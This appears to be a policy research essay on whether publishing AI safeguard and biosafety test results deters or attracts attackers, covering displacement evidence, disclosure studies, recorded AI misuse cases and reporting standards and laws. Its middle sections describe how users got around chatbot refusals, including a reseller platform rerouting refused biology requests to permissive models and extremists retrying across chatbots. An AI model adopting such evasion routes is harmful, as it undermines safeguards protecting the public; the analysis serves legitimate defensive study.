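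A later review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley combined five studies of airport security. CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime-prevention methods, reports an average of about six fewer hijackings and 6.8 more attacks of other kinds per time period. The effect on total attacks was not statistically significant. CrimeSolutions still rates airport screening as "promising" because its rating covers only hijackings. An AI developer could make the same mistake if it counted only the misuse of its own models.

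Four of the five studies used data from within the same two decades, so the five are not independent tests. Other changes in terrorism during those years may also explain part of the rise in other attacks. The detectors caught weapons as well as deterring people, so the studies can't isolate the effect of publicity. A systematic review summarised by Public Safety Canada found almost no high-quality evaluations of any counter-terrorism measure.

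Counting attacks can also hide how much harm they do. According to an article from the US National Science Foundation, Sandler concluded that when terrorists switched from attacking well-guarded facilities to attacking people, there may have been fewer incidents but more harm to people.

Morral and Jackson (2009), in the RAND paper *Understanding the Role of Deterrence in Counterterrorism Security*, call this kind of displacement "risk transfer" and point out that the new target may be one the defender values more. They considered deterrence poorly measured and poorly understood, so their paper offers a conceptual model and a way to compare the deterrent value of different security systems, but no estimate of how many attacks any system has deterred. In aviation security, testers can try to smuggle weapons through a checkpoint and count how many the staff miss, but they can't count the people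 who decided against an attack because they had heard about the checkpoint.

### What hackers do with published flaws

Studies of software security examine what happens when weaknesses, rather than defences, are made public. Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does Information Security Attack Frequency Increase with Vulnerability Disclosure?*, used "honeypots", decoy computers that record attempted break-ins, to compare attacks on secret flaws, public flaws without a patch (a software repair), and public flaws with one.

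On average, flaws with patches attracted the most attacks. After allowing for the time since publication, the researchers found that releasing a patch for a flaw that was already public reduced attacks, while releasing one for an unpublished flaw caused a sudden rise that then faded. A likely reason is that attackers can compare the old and new versions of a program to see what the patch fixed. A patch can therefore reveal a weakness even if the company says nothing about it. The main limitation is that decoys mostly record attackers who try many computers indiscriminately, and may miss those who choose their victims carefully.

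*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* (Mitra and Ransbotham, 2015) used intrusion alerts from a security company's clients to compare flaws that were made public immediately with flaws first disclosed privately to people who could prepare a fix. Immediate publication made attacks start sooner and reach more of the clients, but did not change the total number of attacks.

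Earlier attacks can do more damage even if there are no more of them. Suppose, with invented figures, that hackers make 100 attempts against randomly chosen computers. If 80% of owners have installed the patch, 20 attempts succeed, but if only 30% have, 70 succeed. The study is limited because the people who find flaws choose how to disclose them, so the flaws they publish immediately may differ from the others. The alerts also recorded attempts, which may not have succeeded.

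Attackers don't always exploit publicised flaws widely before defenders can respond. On 21 October 2026 the developers of PHP, a programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. The Next Web reported that security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models. According to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), news of the flaws leaked early, and many people feared that attackers using AI would act before sites installed the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, SC Media UK reported, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoys, but there were no reports of mass attacks.

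The leak warned defenders as well as attackers, and some defenders could protect themselves by restricting access while they waited. That may have helped, but one case can't show what would have happened without the leak. Five days is also too short to rule out break-ins that the victims hadn't yet noticed.

### Which findings carry over to AI and biology

The finding that transfers best to AI is that a company should fix a weakness before publishing it, as happened with GPT-6.2 Astra in November. The sudden rise in attacks after a patch is less of a worry for a model that runs on the developer's own computers, because users can't compare the old and new filters directly, though they may notice new refusals.

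This reasoning doesn't apply to open-weight models that people have already downloaded, or to facts about biology, because there is no quick repair for either. The software studies therefore support publishing gaps in a hosted model's safeguards once they have been repaired, but give no comparable support for publishing details of the information a model contains.

Publishing AI safeguard and biosafety test results would almost certainly displace some attacks too, but we can't infer how many from these cases. Displacement ranged from about a fifth of prevented thefts in the published Mexican study to perhaps all of the prevented hijackings. In the earlier invented example, publicity reduced successful attacks only if more than 37.5% of attackers gave up, a threshold the Mexican thieves would meet but the hijackers wouldn't. Someone determined to kill large numbers of people probably resembles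 the hijackers more. Distance also limited displacement in Mexico, whereas an open-weight model is equally easy to download everywhere.

Hijackers' switch to other attacks may have left the public no safer, but a switch away from biology could prevent the worst outcomes. Someone who gives up on biology and builds a bomb may still kill people, but is very unlikely to kill as many as an epidemic could. An attacker who only switches from one AI model to another is still working on a biological weapon. This supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's case for publicising how hard biological weapons are to make, rather than how well one company guards its product.

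The burglary studies are a poor guide to how long a reputation for strong safeguards would last. A burglar can't easily check whether the police are watching a street without taking a risk, but someone who doubts a chatbot's safeguards can test them with a few harmless-looking questions. The developer may be watching, but a blocked question rarely leads to arrest. Attackers would probably see through exaggerated claims about filters sooner than those about patrols, and might then doubt accurate claims as well.

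Monitoring after the event is more like LoJack, because users can't test whether someone will later review a conversation. If several companies announced such reviews, a would-be attacker might worry about all of their models, much as American thieves had to worry that any car might have LoJack. That uncertainty can't apply to a model running on the attacker's own computer.

None of these predictions will be easy to test. Gonzalez-Navarro could detect a fall from 247 thefts a year to 128. If there were an average of only five serious attempts at a biological attack per decade, publicity that halved the rate would reduce this to two or three. But even if the publicity had no effect, there would be about a one-in-eight chance of two or fewer attempts in a decade. Many attempts also remain secret, so a quiet decade could mean that publicity had worked, that few people had tried, or that the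 authorities had missed some who did.

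## What recorded misuse of AI shows about deterrence

Biological attacks are too rare for anyone to work out how many a published safety report has prevented. Attempts to misuse AI models are far more common, and developers keep records of the ones they catch. These records show that many people keep trying after they encounter a safeguard, but contain almost nothing about people who heard of the safeguards and never tried.

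### Anthropic's five biology cases

The most detailed record is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One chapter describes five cases in which people used Claude for work that could support biological weapons. As far as Anthropic knew, no other company had published evidence of this kind. The earlier disclosures by OpenAI and Google that the report mentions concern competitors copying those companies' models.

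| Research | What the biology classifiers did | What Claude contributed |
|---|---|---|
| Changing the chikungunya virus so that it spreads better and evades immunity | Blocked the grant application | Later, editing of research documents |
| Adapting bird flu to mammals | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models | Mostly clerical help, by Anthropic's estimate |
| How orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, evade immunity | Allowed it, because the stated aim was to weaken the virus | A complete grant application in about an hour |
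| A catalogue of animal venoms, with software to optimise them | Allowed most of it | Help with building both |
| Redesigning toxins by computer for a national programme | Allowed most of it | Research help and progress reports |

By design, the classifiers allowed most of the venom and toxin work. Anthropic built them to keep novices away from known weapons, but these researchers were designing new molecules that could become either medicines or poisons.

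The users were working scientists, and Anthropic does not claim that they intended harm. At least four of the five projects had links to state funding or state institutions. The chikungunya application, for example, looked like civilian research, but the work was planned for a military institute. Even the scientists may not know what their work is for. Anthropic points out that most researchers in the Soviet weapons programme thought they were doing basic or defensive science.

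Anthropic also reviewed 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of hostile states and found about 35 separate research efforts. It described most of them as ordinary civilian science and some as having notable potential for misuse. Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons* reported all 35 as potentially concerning, which overstated the number of concerning efforts.

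### Users who came anyway

In every case the users concealed something, usually their location or identity. Anthropic doesn't offer its models in their regions, so even a scientist there who wanted help with crop yields would have had to hide. The concealment therefore doesn't by itself show that the users knew about the biology safeguards and were not deterred. The toxin researcher also asked Claude to keep the progress reports vague about which toxin and viral proteins the work involved. Those reports were for other people to read, so the vagueness may have had nothing to do with Anthropic.

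The chikungunya case is better evidence. The application came through an unauthorised platform that resold access to AI models to dozens of life scientists. Its developers knew that Claude's refusals annoyed these customers, so they had the platform pass refused requests to a competitor's model. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator returned within days. The developers then changed the platform to send sensitive biology questions directly to more permissive models, and wrote a test that failed if such a question reached Claude.

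This is the clearest recorded example of displacement in biology. The developers were responding to refusals of their customers' requests, and nothing in Anthropic's account suggests that a model report influenced them. Although the chikungunya research continued, the change would also have made Anthropic's figures look better, because its classifiers would have received fewer dangerous requests from the platform, much as if the scientists had given up.

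Anthropic considers the bird flu case a success because its classifiers confined the researcher to models that could offer little help. That is plausible, though the researcher could also have stayed with an older model because of price or habit. The researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, so the safeguards reduced the value of the help without ending the project.

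A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets was just as persistent. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of its requests but not all. The group test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude why the test had failed. By the time Anthropic banned the accounts, the group had built simulation software that could run without Claude.

All these users had training, colleagues and other tools, so they are among the people publicity is least likely to deter. Anthropic also chose the cases because they were notable. The users' persistence is therefore poor evidence of how a lone novice would behave, since a novice might give up after one refusal and never appear in a case study.

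### The people who leave no trace

A company can't tell from its records how many people its safeguards deterred. Suppose it catches 40 people misusing its model in a year. Perhaps 50 people considered misusing it, 10 gave up when they heard about the safeguards, and the company caught the other 40. Or perhaps 400 people considered it, 320 gave up, and the company caught half of the remaining 80. The company's records would be the same in both cases, even though publicity deterred 20% of people in the first and 80% in the second.

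A change in the number of people caught is just as hard to interpret. If the company publishes a report on its safeguards and then catches 25 people instead of 40, the other 15 may have given up, moved to another model or learned to hide better. If it catches 60, the report may have attracted people, or the company may have started looking harder.

The amount of misuse a company records depends heavily on how hard it looks. Between March 2025 and March 2026 Anthropic banned 832 accounts that it later analysed for misuse related to hacking. It found them through automated safeguards and its own investigations, so the total depends on the quality of the software and the number of investigators as well as on how many people attempted misuse. The number of accounts is also a poor guide to the number of people involved. The orthopoxvirus application came from an account that served more than a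 dozen unrelated customers, and DW reports that extremists on Telegram have shared the cost of ChatGPT subscriptions.

### What the September report told its readers

By publishing the cases, Anthropic also signalled how well it detects misuse, and parts of that signal should worry a hostile reader. One blocked grant application led investigators to a platform with dozens of users. Anthropic looks at patterns across many conversations, connects accounts that appear unrelated, and passes what it learns to governments and other AI companies. Anyone who thought that only openly dangerous questions would attract attention now has reason to doubt it.

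Other parts are more encouraging to attackers. The banned operator returned within days, which suggests that a ban is mainly an inconvenience. Anthropic also wrote that its older models are less protected, and described kinds of research that its classifiers were not designed to block.

The company withheld the scientists' institutions and countries. It said it was also withholding the specific biological agents, but it named chikungunya and remarked on why that virus might suit an attacker. The remark is an attention hazard in Bostrom's sense, and regulators could have understood the case without it.

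States may react differently from individuals. A government that reads the report will learn that an American company has seen its scientists' grant applications and progress reports. Anthropic considers such documents useful for defence because researchers unintentionally reveal secrets in them. The government might then forbid its scientists to use American models. Misuse of Claude would fall, but the research could continue on a domestic model, where neither Anthropic nor the authorities it informs would see it.

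Many more people will have seen the headlines than the report. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* suggested that the biology cases might be the most worrying in the report. The classifiers allowed most of the work in three of the five cases, so the word "blocked" in that headline and the one from Scripps News makes the safeguards sound more effective than they were. Any deterrent effect of the headlines would have depended on that overstatement.

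### Boko Haram's use of chatbots

Anthropic could see what its users typed but had to guess what they thought of the safeguards. Antonia Juelich, who studies terrorism and technology at the University of Cambridge, asked some AI users directly. Juelich's *God Has Helped Us, and So Will AI*, published in July 2026, is based on 57 interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist movement in north-east Nigeria.

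HSToday's *ISIS-Backed Terror Group Using Major AI Tools to Plan Attacks* reports that an ISIS-backed terror group used six chatbots, including ChatGPT, Claude and the Chinese model DeepSeek, to improve weapons, plan attacks and review them afterwards. The Indian Express' *How terrorist groups are using AI to gain an edge in battle* describes one case in which fighters asked how to jump motorcycles over the trench around an army base. The group used AI only for conventional weapons and attacks, though some former members were open to the idea of mass-casualty weapons.

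Both main factions set up AI units of five to 20 people each, according to ASIS International's *Terrorist Groups Use AI as a Battle Consultant*. Islamic State operatives trained one faction, and other jihadist contacts trained its rival. Ordinary fighters generally couldn't use the chatbots themselves and had to pass questions to a commander or the unit.

The interviews bear on deterrence in three ways:

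- **Refusals.** Former members said chatbots sometimes refused requests about weapons, explosives and attack planning, but they found this manageable. Trained users tried again or asked their outside trainers for help. One even told Juelich, as Modern Ghana's *How jihadist groups like Boko Haram use AI for acts of terror* reports, "There is nothing we haven't received an answer on."
- **Monitoring.** Members abandoned accounts that had become risky to use. Chow (2026), in *Boko Haram exploited US and Chinese AI chatbots for attacks*, reports that the laptops at training sessions came with privacy and encryption software. The group evidently took the possibility of surveillance seriously, but responded by taking precautions.
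- **Choice of model.** Members used the chatbots more or less interchangeably, and if one refused they could ask another. A convincing report about the safeguards on any single model would therefore have made little difference to them.

Monitoring seems to influence which tool some extremists choose. Newser's *ISIS Affiliate Pushes Recruits to Embrace AI* describes a publication linked to Islamic State that ranked the well-known AI models. The publication directed readers with "sensitive queries" to tools that promise more privacy, and criticised systems that it claimed had ties to the Israeli military. Its readers would be interested in a published ranking of which models refuse the fewest requests.

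In the accounts of Juelich's work, members learned about safeguards from their trainers and from the refusals they encountered. None of the accounts mentions anyone reading a developer's report. If that is typical, published results reach such groups mainly through a few specialists, who can test a claim themselves in an afternoon.

The methods that members described in the interviews mostly date from before the end of 2024, although Chow reports some use as late as mid-2025. Anthropic's ASL-3 classifiers launched in May 2025 and did not initially cover conventional weapons. The interviews therefore show only how a trained group dealt with older and weaker safeguards on conventional weapons. Juelich did not test whether the same methods would still work or measure how much AI had improved the group's abilities.

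Google disputes how useful the answers were, telling The New York Times that its experts had reviewed the research and found the responses "neither specific nor detailed enough to result in misuse". Google has an interest in that conclusion, but it may be right, since people with little training can be satisfied with an answer that an expert would consider poor. But the members' own opinion matters more for deterrence, and they kept using the chatbots because they believed the tools worked.

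Individuals have also asked chatbots for help with little apparent fear of surveillance. According to The Indian Express, Aaron Zelin of the Washington Institute for Near East Policy found that several suspected Islamic State supporters in America and Western Europe had asked ChatGPT about targets and methods. None of these inquiries led to a successful plot.

### News reports of weak safeguards

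Newspapers sometimes publish alarming accounts of how AI models behave. In April 2026 The New York Times described more than a dozen conversations in which chatbots had given biosecurity experts detailed answers about obtaining, modifying and releasing pathogens. La Nación's translation of the article, *Bots de IA le explicaron a científicos cómo fabricar armas biológicas*, describes how an AI company hired David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, to test a model before its release. Relman asked the Times not to name the pathogen involved because he feared inspiring an attack. The company added some safeguards after the test, but Relman considered them insufficient.

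Google, OpenAI and Anthropic replied that the answers reflected publicly available information and did not enable real-world harm, SFist reports. Other experts in the article partly supported them. The virologist Gustavo Palacios compared making a working weapon to taking apart and reassembling a Swiss watch, according to La Tercera's *Qué se sabe de los bots de IA*. But public information can still be hard to find, select and put in order, and a chatbot may do that work. By September, Anthropic itself said it could no longer give an assurance that its current models were well below the level at which they could help a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research.

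The companies' reply is mildly discouraging to an attacker because it implies that a chatbot adds little to an internet search. The rest of the coverage is more likely to attract attackers because it named several chatbots that had answered, included an expert's comparison of current protections to a flimsy wooden fence, and mentioned that older versions with fewer filters were still available.

SFist, La Nación and La Tercera do not report any rise in attempted misuse. Their coverage was about the tests themselves and came too early to show an effect. The companies could compare the number of suspicious biology requests before and after the article appeared, but none has published such a comparison.

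In a larger set of tests that appeared in July, Tech Against Terrorism, a UN-supported nonprofit, put thousands of prompts based on real terrorism cases to more than two dozen leading models. The Indian Express reports that the models fully refused 57% of the prompts. They declined about 80% of those on explosives, but only about a third of those on improvised chemical weapons. Such figures put useful pressure on developers, but an attacker can also use them to choose which subject to try.

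### Whether safeguards work at all

Evidence that safeguards reduce harm does not show that publicising them also reduces harm. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 people with strong forecasting records to estimate the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI models could match a team of top virologists on a troubleshooting test. It fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on companies' models and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

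These are opinions, and the 0.4% figure combines two measures. More importantly for deterrence, the survey included no question about whether it matters that attackers know about the safeguards, so the experts could have given the same answers about an unannounced filter.

Research on cybercrime also leaves deterrence unmeasured. Particle.news' *Major Study Finds Generative AI Has Yet to Transform Cybercrime* summarises work by researchers from Cambridge, Edinburgh and Strathclyde, who analysed 97,895 discussion threads from underground forums. They found that the safety rules on major chatbots limited harmful output, and that most ways around those rules soon stopped working. This is good evidence that safeguards obstruct criminals who try to use chatbots, but it doesn't show how many never tried because of something they had read.

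### How to study the effect of publicity

A study of deterrence would have to separate the effect of announcing a safeguard from the effect of the safeguard itself. Several developers could strengthen their protections quietly and then announce the change at different times, with an outside body choosing the order at random. If attempted misuse fell after each announcement, publicity would be the likely cause.

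There are too few leading developers for such a comparison to be convincing on its own, but each could make separate announcements about several kinds of misuse. If six developers each made one announcement on each of four subjects, such as fraud, hacking, explosives and biology, there would be 24 announcements to spread over a year. The researchers would also need to record how much news coverage each announcement received.

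Every available measure of the result has a bias:

| Measure | What it might show | Main bias |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged requests per million conversations | Whether fewer people try | Better hiding lowers the count, and better detection raises it |
| Banned accounts | How many persistent users remain | One person may have many accounts, and one account may serve many people |
| Flagged requests at other developers | Movement to competing models | Companies define misuse differently, and the least careful may not look for it |
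| Downloads and online discussion of open-weight models | Movement to models that nobody monitors | Nearly all downloads are harmless, and private use is invisible |
| Posts on criminal and extremist forums | Frustration, or advice to give up | People boast, and careful people post nothing |
| Interviews with offenders | Whether they had heard of the safeguards, and what they did next | Most had already decided to offend, and memories are unreliable |

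Researchers could correct part of the bias in flagged requests by having testers submit the same set of disguised requests before and after each announcement, without telling the team that runs the detection system. If the system caught 60% of them both times, a fall in the number of real requests flagged would be unlikely to come from a change in the system. The test wouldn't show whether real users had become better at disguising their requests.

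Displacement is a more awkward problem because people who switch developers contaminate the comparison group. Suppose two developers each flag 200 requests a month. One announces its safeguards and its count falls to 140, while the other announces nothing and its count rises to 230. Subtracting one change from the other would suggest that the announcement prevented 90 requests. But if the extra 30 came from people who had switched, at most 30 of the missing 60 disappeared because people gave up. The researchers would therefore need to add up the counts from all the developers, and even then they would miss anyone who had moved to an open-weight model.

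There are enough recorded cases to measure deterrence for some kinds of misuse, but not for biology. Anthropic's 832 bans for hacking come to about 16 a week, or 128 in eight weeks. If an announcement cut this by 20%, to about 102 in the next eight weeks, the drop could easily be chance. A 30% cut would probably be detectable if the bans were independent of each other, but they often aren't, because one investigation can close a whole network of accounts. Confirmed biology cases are much rarer, so researchers would have to study fraud or hacking first and then argue about how far the results apply to biology.

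Starting with fraud would also limit the harm if an announcement attracted people instead of deterring them. Every announcement in the study would be true and only its timing would vary, so nobody would have to mislead the public as Smith and colleagues imagined the police doing. Some customers and regulators would, however, hear about an improvement a few months late.

Interviews are slow but could provide information that counts of misuse can't. Juelich told Modern Ghana that getting former members to talk had depended on almost ten years of work on the group. Most interviews of this kind are with people who used AI, so they leave out those whom safeguards deterred. Researchers could also interview people convicted of planning attacks without a chatbot's help, and ask whether they had considered using one and why they decided against it. Some will have known nothing about chatbots, and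 others may invent a reason that makes them sound careful. But police often have a convicted plotter's search history, which could show whether that person had read about a model's safeguards before choosing another method.

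## Ways of publishing results without arming attackers

Developers must decide what to include in their next model report long before anyone finishes an experiment on the effects of publicity. Several organisations have written rules to help them. Most of these rules concern capability evaluations, but developers face the same choices when they test their safeguards.

### The Frontier Model Forum's three tiers

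The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for leading AI developers, published *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, which sorts the contents of a biology evaluation into tiers according to who should see them. Eight items, marked with an asterisk, may change tier depending on the results.

| Tier | Audience | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everyone | Research question; scientific domain; general methods; full methods for public benchmarks; participants' backgrounds; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; results on public benchmarks; limitations |
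| 2 | Trusted researchers, other developers, key suppliers and relevant government agencies | Full threat models\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis and interpretation\*; ways the testers enhanced the model\* |
| 3 | The developer and others who need the information to protect the model, sometimes including government | Specific vulnerabilities\*; training data; private datasets |

By default, information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm there. The public should still learn quite a lot, including the model's general risk level before and after safeguards, how well human participants did, and one example question per benchmark with hazardous details removed. A full threat model, which describes who might attack and how, goes only to trusted contacts, and even they should see little of it for the most serious threats.

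If an evaluation finds a weakness that attackers could exploit, the developer should hold back the findings until it has fixed the problem or a set period, such as 12 months, has passed. It can then share the details more widely. The time limit works better for a model that runs on the developer's own computers than for an open-weight one, though after a year most attackers would probably prefer a newer model.

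The advice on naming models is inconsistent. One passage recommends naming a vulnerable model that is already public, so that outside experts can help reduce the danger. Another recommends against publishing that a particular model has a weakness that could significantly increase biological risk. A permissive open-weight model fits both descriptions, and SecureBio had to decide whether to name such models when it published its refusal rates.

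According to the footnotes, many experts wanted developers to publish how testers enhanced a model, for example by giving it extra tools or training, because readers can't interpret a low score without knowing how hard the testers tried. Others feared that these details would show attackers how to get more out of the model. The Forum didn't find enough agreement to make the details public, but suggests that developers could publish the number of hours spent or the general approach. It also accepts that experts may disagree with its tiers more broadly, and that evaluators might sometimes share private datasets with trusted colleagues.

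### When a short report gives the result away

Some experts want developers to publish more than usual when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability, because the extra detail lets outsiders check the claim and is less likely to be hazardous. But if a model crosses a danger threshold, the Forum accepts that its developer may publish little more than the overall risk level. Anyone who knows about this practice can treat a short report as a sign of danger.

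Suppose that 20 of 100 models have crossed a danger threshold and all 20 get short reports. Of the other 80, eight also get short reports because their developers were in a hurry or wanted to protect trade secrets. A reader who sees a short report should raise their estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 20% to 71%, since 20 of the 28 short reports describe dangerous models.

An omission that hints at the risk level matters little if the report states that level anyway, as the Forum recommends. Gaps within a report can reveal more. If a developer describes its tests on bacteria and toxins at length but publishes almost nothing on viruses, a reader can guess where the model is most capable. A section that was detailed in a company's spring report but is only a sentence long in its autumn report can give a similar clue. The Forum lets developers withhold the branch of biology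 if the results are worrying, so whether they name it may depend on what they found.

A developer can avoid most of this signalling by choosing the level of detail before it sees the results and applying it to every model. Governments follow the same logic when they "neither confirm nor deny" certain facts, an answer that protects a secret only if officials also give it when there is nothing to hide. The public would see less evidence about harmless models, even though those are the safest to describe in full. Giving an outside reviewer the complete results in every case would partly make up for this.

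### The STREAM reporting standard

The Forum's tiers tell developers who may see each kind of information, but not how to report a test clearly. *STREAM (ChemBio)* fills much of that gap for chemical and biological benchmarks. Its 28 criteria, refined with comments from 23 experts in government, companies, universities and civil society, fall into six groups:

- **Relevance to a threat.** The report should explain what danger the test concerns, give an example question, and say which scores would count as strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability.
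- **Construction and grading.** Readers should learn how many questions there were, who wrote the answers and how graders handled disagreements.
- **Testing conditions.** The report should identify the version tested, say which safeguards were switched on, and describe how testers tried to get the best performance out of it.
- **Model performance.** A score should come with a measure of uncertainty and the number of runs.
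- **Comparison.** Readers need human scores, or an explanation of why there are none and some other point of comparison.
- **Interpretation.** The developer should explain its conclusion, what results would have changed it, how long staff had to consider the results before release, and any notable disagreements among them.

A report earns one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing for the rest. A high total means that the developer described its tests well, but the tests may still be poor or the model unsafe.

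Some of these requirements conflict with the Forum's tiers. STREAM calls for a public description of the attacker, the route to misuse and the testers' techniques, while the Forum would restrict full threat models and those techniques to trusted experts. STREAM's solution is attestation, which lets a developer leave out a sensitive detail without losing points if an independent body, such as a government AI safety institute, receives the detail from the developer and provides a statement about it for the report.

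Redacting a detail can also preserve much of its value. One of STREAM's sample entries redacts the pathogen's name and nearly all of the answer from an invented test question, but readers can still see the structure of the task, roughly how long the missing passages were, and that the question was of about average difficulty. With this information, they can tell a quiz from a demanding planning exercise.

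In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (October 2025), Reed, McCaslin and Righetti applied the standard to three reports from that spring, for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Between them, the three reports at least partly met 16 of the 23 criteria they counted, and fully met eight of those. No single report came close to that total. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test but only 8 of 22 for another. The best result for any test was 11 of 23 in Anthropic's report and 5 of 19 in Google's.

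Fear of helping attackers can't explain every omission from published test results. Google's report compared Gemini only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores from other publications, Gemini beat the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the other three, although in one comparison the humans took a harder version of the test. An attacker could have looked up the same scores, so omitting them mainly made the report less useful to ordinary readers.

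OpenAI reported results on an easier version of a virology test, which hid o3's improvement over its predecessor, o1. Both models scored 59% on that version, but on the harder one o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. OpenAI's report came out before the test's makers had published their recommended method, so the choice of version was not necessarily an attempt to hide anything.

All three reports missed the same seven criteria. They gave no example questions, no full account of the testers' techniques and no concrete results that would have overturned their conclusions. Security concerns could justify withholding some of the techniques, and redacting the example questions would have removed most of the danger in publishing them. It is harder to see how an attacker would benefit from knowing which results would have overturned a report's conclusions.

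The comparison is now old, and Reed and colleagues already thought reports were becoming more detailed. STREAM's first version also doesn't cover red-teaming or uplift studies, and it isn't designed for safeguard evaluations. A developer that wants to report how often its filters fail has no equally detailed standard to follow.

### RAND's disclosure procedure

RAND's Meselson Center, which works on biological threats, has a procedure for deciding whether to publish its own research. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra, Sperisen and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-part form that researchers complete near the beginning of a project and again at the end.

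Part I has ten questions and usually takes less than half an hour. Researchers complete it along with their proposal, explaining what hazardous information the work might produce, who could misuse it, what good it might do and how they plan to share it. A project with no such hazard passes quickly. Part II has 16 questions and takes about an hour. Researchers fill it in within eight weeks of starting and no later than the halfway point, when they know more about what they are likely to find.

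Four of the Part II questions concern the likelihood of harm and four concern its consequences, including how well anyone could prevent, detect or trace misuse. Researchers score each from 1 to 5. They average the scores on each side, adjust them using RAND's instructions and find the result on a five-by-five matrix:

| Risk group | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Low | Proceed without restrictions |
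| Intermediate | Publish the results without hazardous methods or data |
| High | Do the research, but share the results only with people who need them |
| Critical | Do not do the research |

For example, a project that scores 3 for likelihood and 2 for consequences falls into the intermediate group. The centre's leaders start from this score, read the researchers' explanations and can call in a review board, but they make the final decision themselves.

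Atanda and colleagues warn that the matrix is weakest for unlikely disasters, because it can put a 0.01% chance and a 1% chance in the same box. For a disaster that would kill a million people, those chances mean 100 and 10,000 expected deaths. Many biological risks are of this kind, so the centre recommends extra care and, where possible, a direct calculation.

An AI developer could follow the procedure's timing and plan publication before the tests begin. This would make it harder to let the results determine the length of the report, although RAND allows the plan to change later. The "critical" recommendation is less suited to AI developers. A laboratory can prevent a dangerous discovery by cancelling an experiment, but a developer that cancels a test still has the same model and knows less about it. The developer would do better to run the test and restrict the results, or to hold back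 the model.

### What the law requires

The Forum, STREAM and RAND can only offer advice. Laws now set a minimum for what the largest developers must publish, but leave them considerable freedom over the details.

| Law or code | Public | Only to authorities |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | A safety framework and, with each new model, summaries of risk assessments, their results and outsiders' involvement | Summaries of risks from the company's internal use of models, normally every three months; serious incidents, normally within 15 days |
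| New York's RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | Much the same as California | Much the same, but incidents within 72 hours |
| EU code of practice, voluntary | Summaries of the framework and model report, where needed to assess or reduce serious risks | The fuller framework and model report; serious incidents |

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) imposes its main publication duties on companies with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. These companies may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

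The duty to give reasons for redactions should help readers distinguish commercial secrecy from security, the two motives Swire separated. But California doesn't require companies to send the unredacted report to anyone, and its confidential summaries cover only risks from models that companies use internally. A false reason for a redaction might therefore be discovered only if the state's attorney general investigated.

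The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how a company manages it, unless the company made them reasonably and in good faith. This would rule out a bluff like the imaginary police measures that Smith and colleagues discussed. The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is small for a company worth hundreds of billions, so damage to its reputation probably matters more. Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026) quotes the law's author, Scott Wiener, saying in February that it was too soon to judge how well the law was working.

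New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), uses California's redaction rule almost word for word. Repeat violations can bring a penalty of up to $3 million, and a new state office can consider requiring companies to publish more.

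Illinois followed in July 2026 with the first state requirement for annual independent audits, which begin in 2028. Lawyers' summaries differ on whether state authorities will see the full reports. The National Law Review's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* (2026) reports that they will, while the public gets redacted summaries. Hunton's *Illinois Governor Signs Frontier AI Model Law* (2026) reports that the authorities will also receive summarised and redacted versions. If the first account is right, Illinois officials will be able to check what companies have removed from the public versions, which California's law doesn't guarantee.

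Developers of the largest general-purpose models have had legal duties under the EU's AI Act since August 2025. They can show that they comply by following the EU's code of practice, published in July 2025. Those that sign its safety chapter give the European Commission's AI Office a detailed model report, but the summary they publish can omit material that would weaken their safeguards or reveal commercial secrets. European officials should therefore learn more about a model's defences than the public does. The AI Act also covers more models than the American laws, because its threshold is 10^25 operations, a tenth of theirs (Mondaq, *Illinois Imposes Transparency And Safety Obligations On Frontier AI Systems*, 2026).

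The federal government has tried to limit the state laws. DWT's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains that in December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI rules they considered too burdensome. A later order set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. In June 2026 two House members, one from each party, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that the bill would also require large developers to publish their risk assessment results before each release and undergo independent audits every six months. Developers would therefore still have to publish even if the bill replaced the state laws. In October, AEI's *Regulating the Frontier*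 (2026) still treated the three states' laws as the rules that hold developers to their safety commitments.

None of the three American laws specifies how detailed a summary of test results must be. A company could probably comply by publishing a few paragraphs, so voluntary standards will still determine much of what attackers and the public can read.

### A managed publication in *Science*

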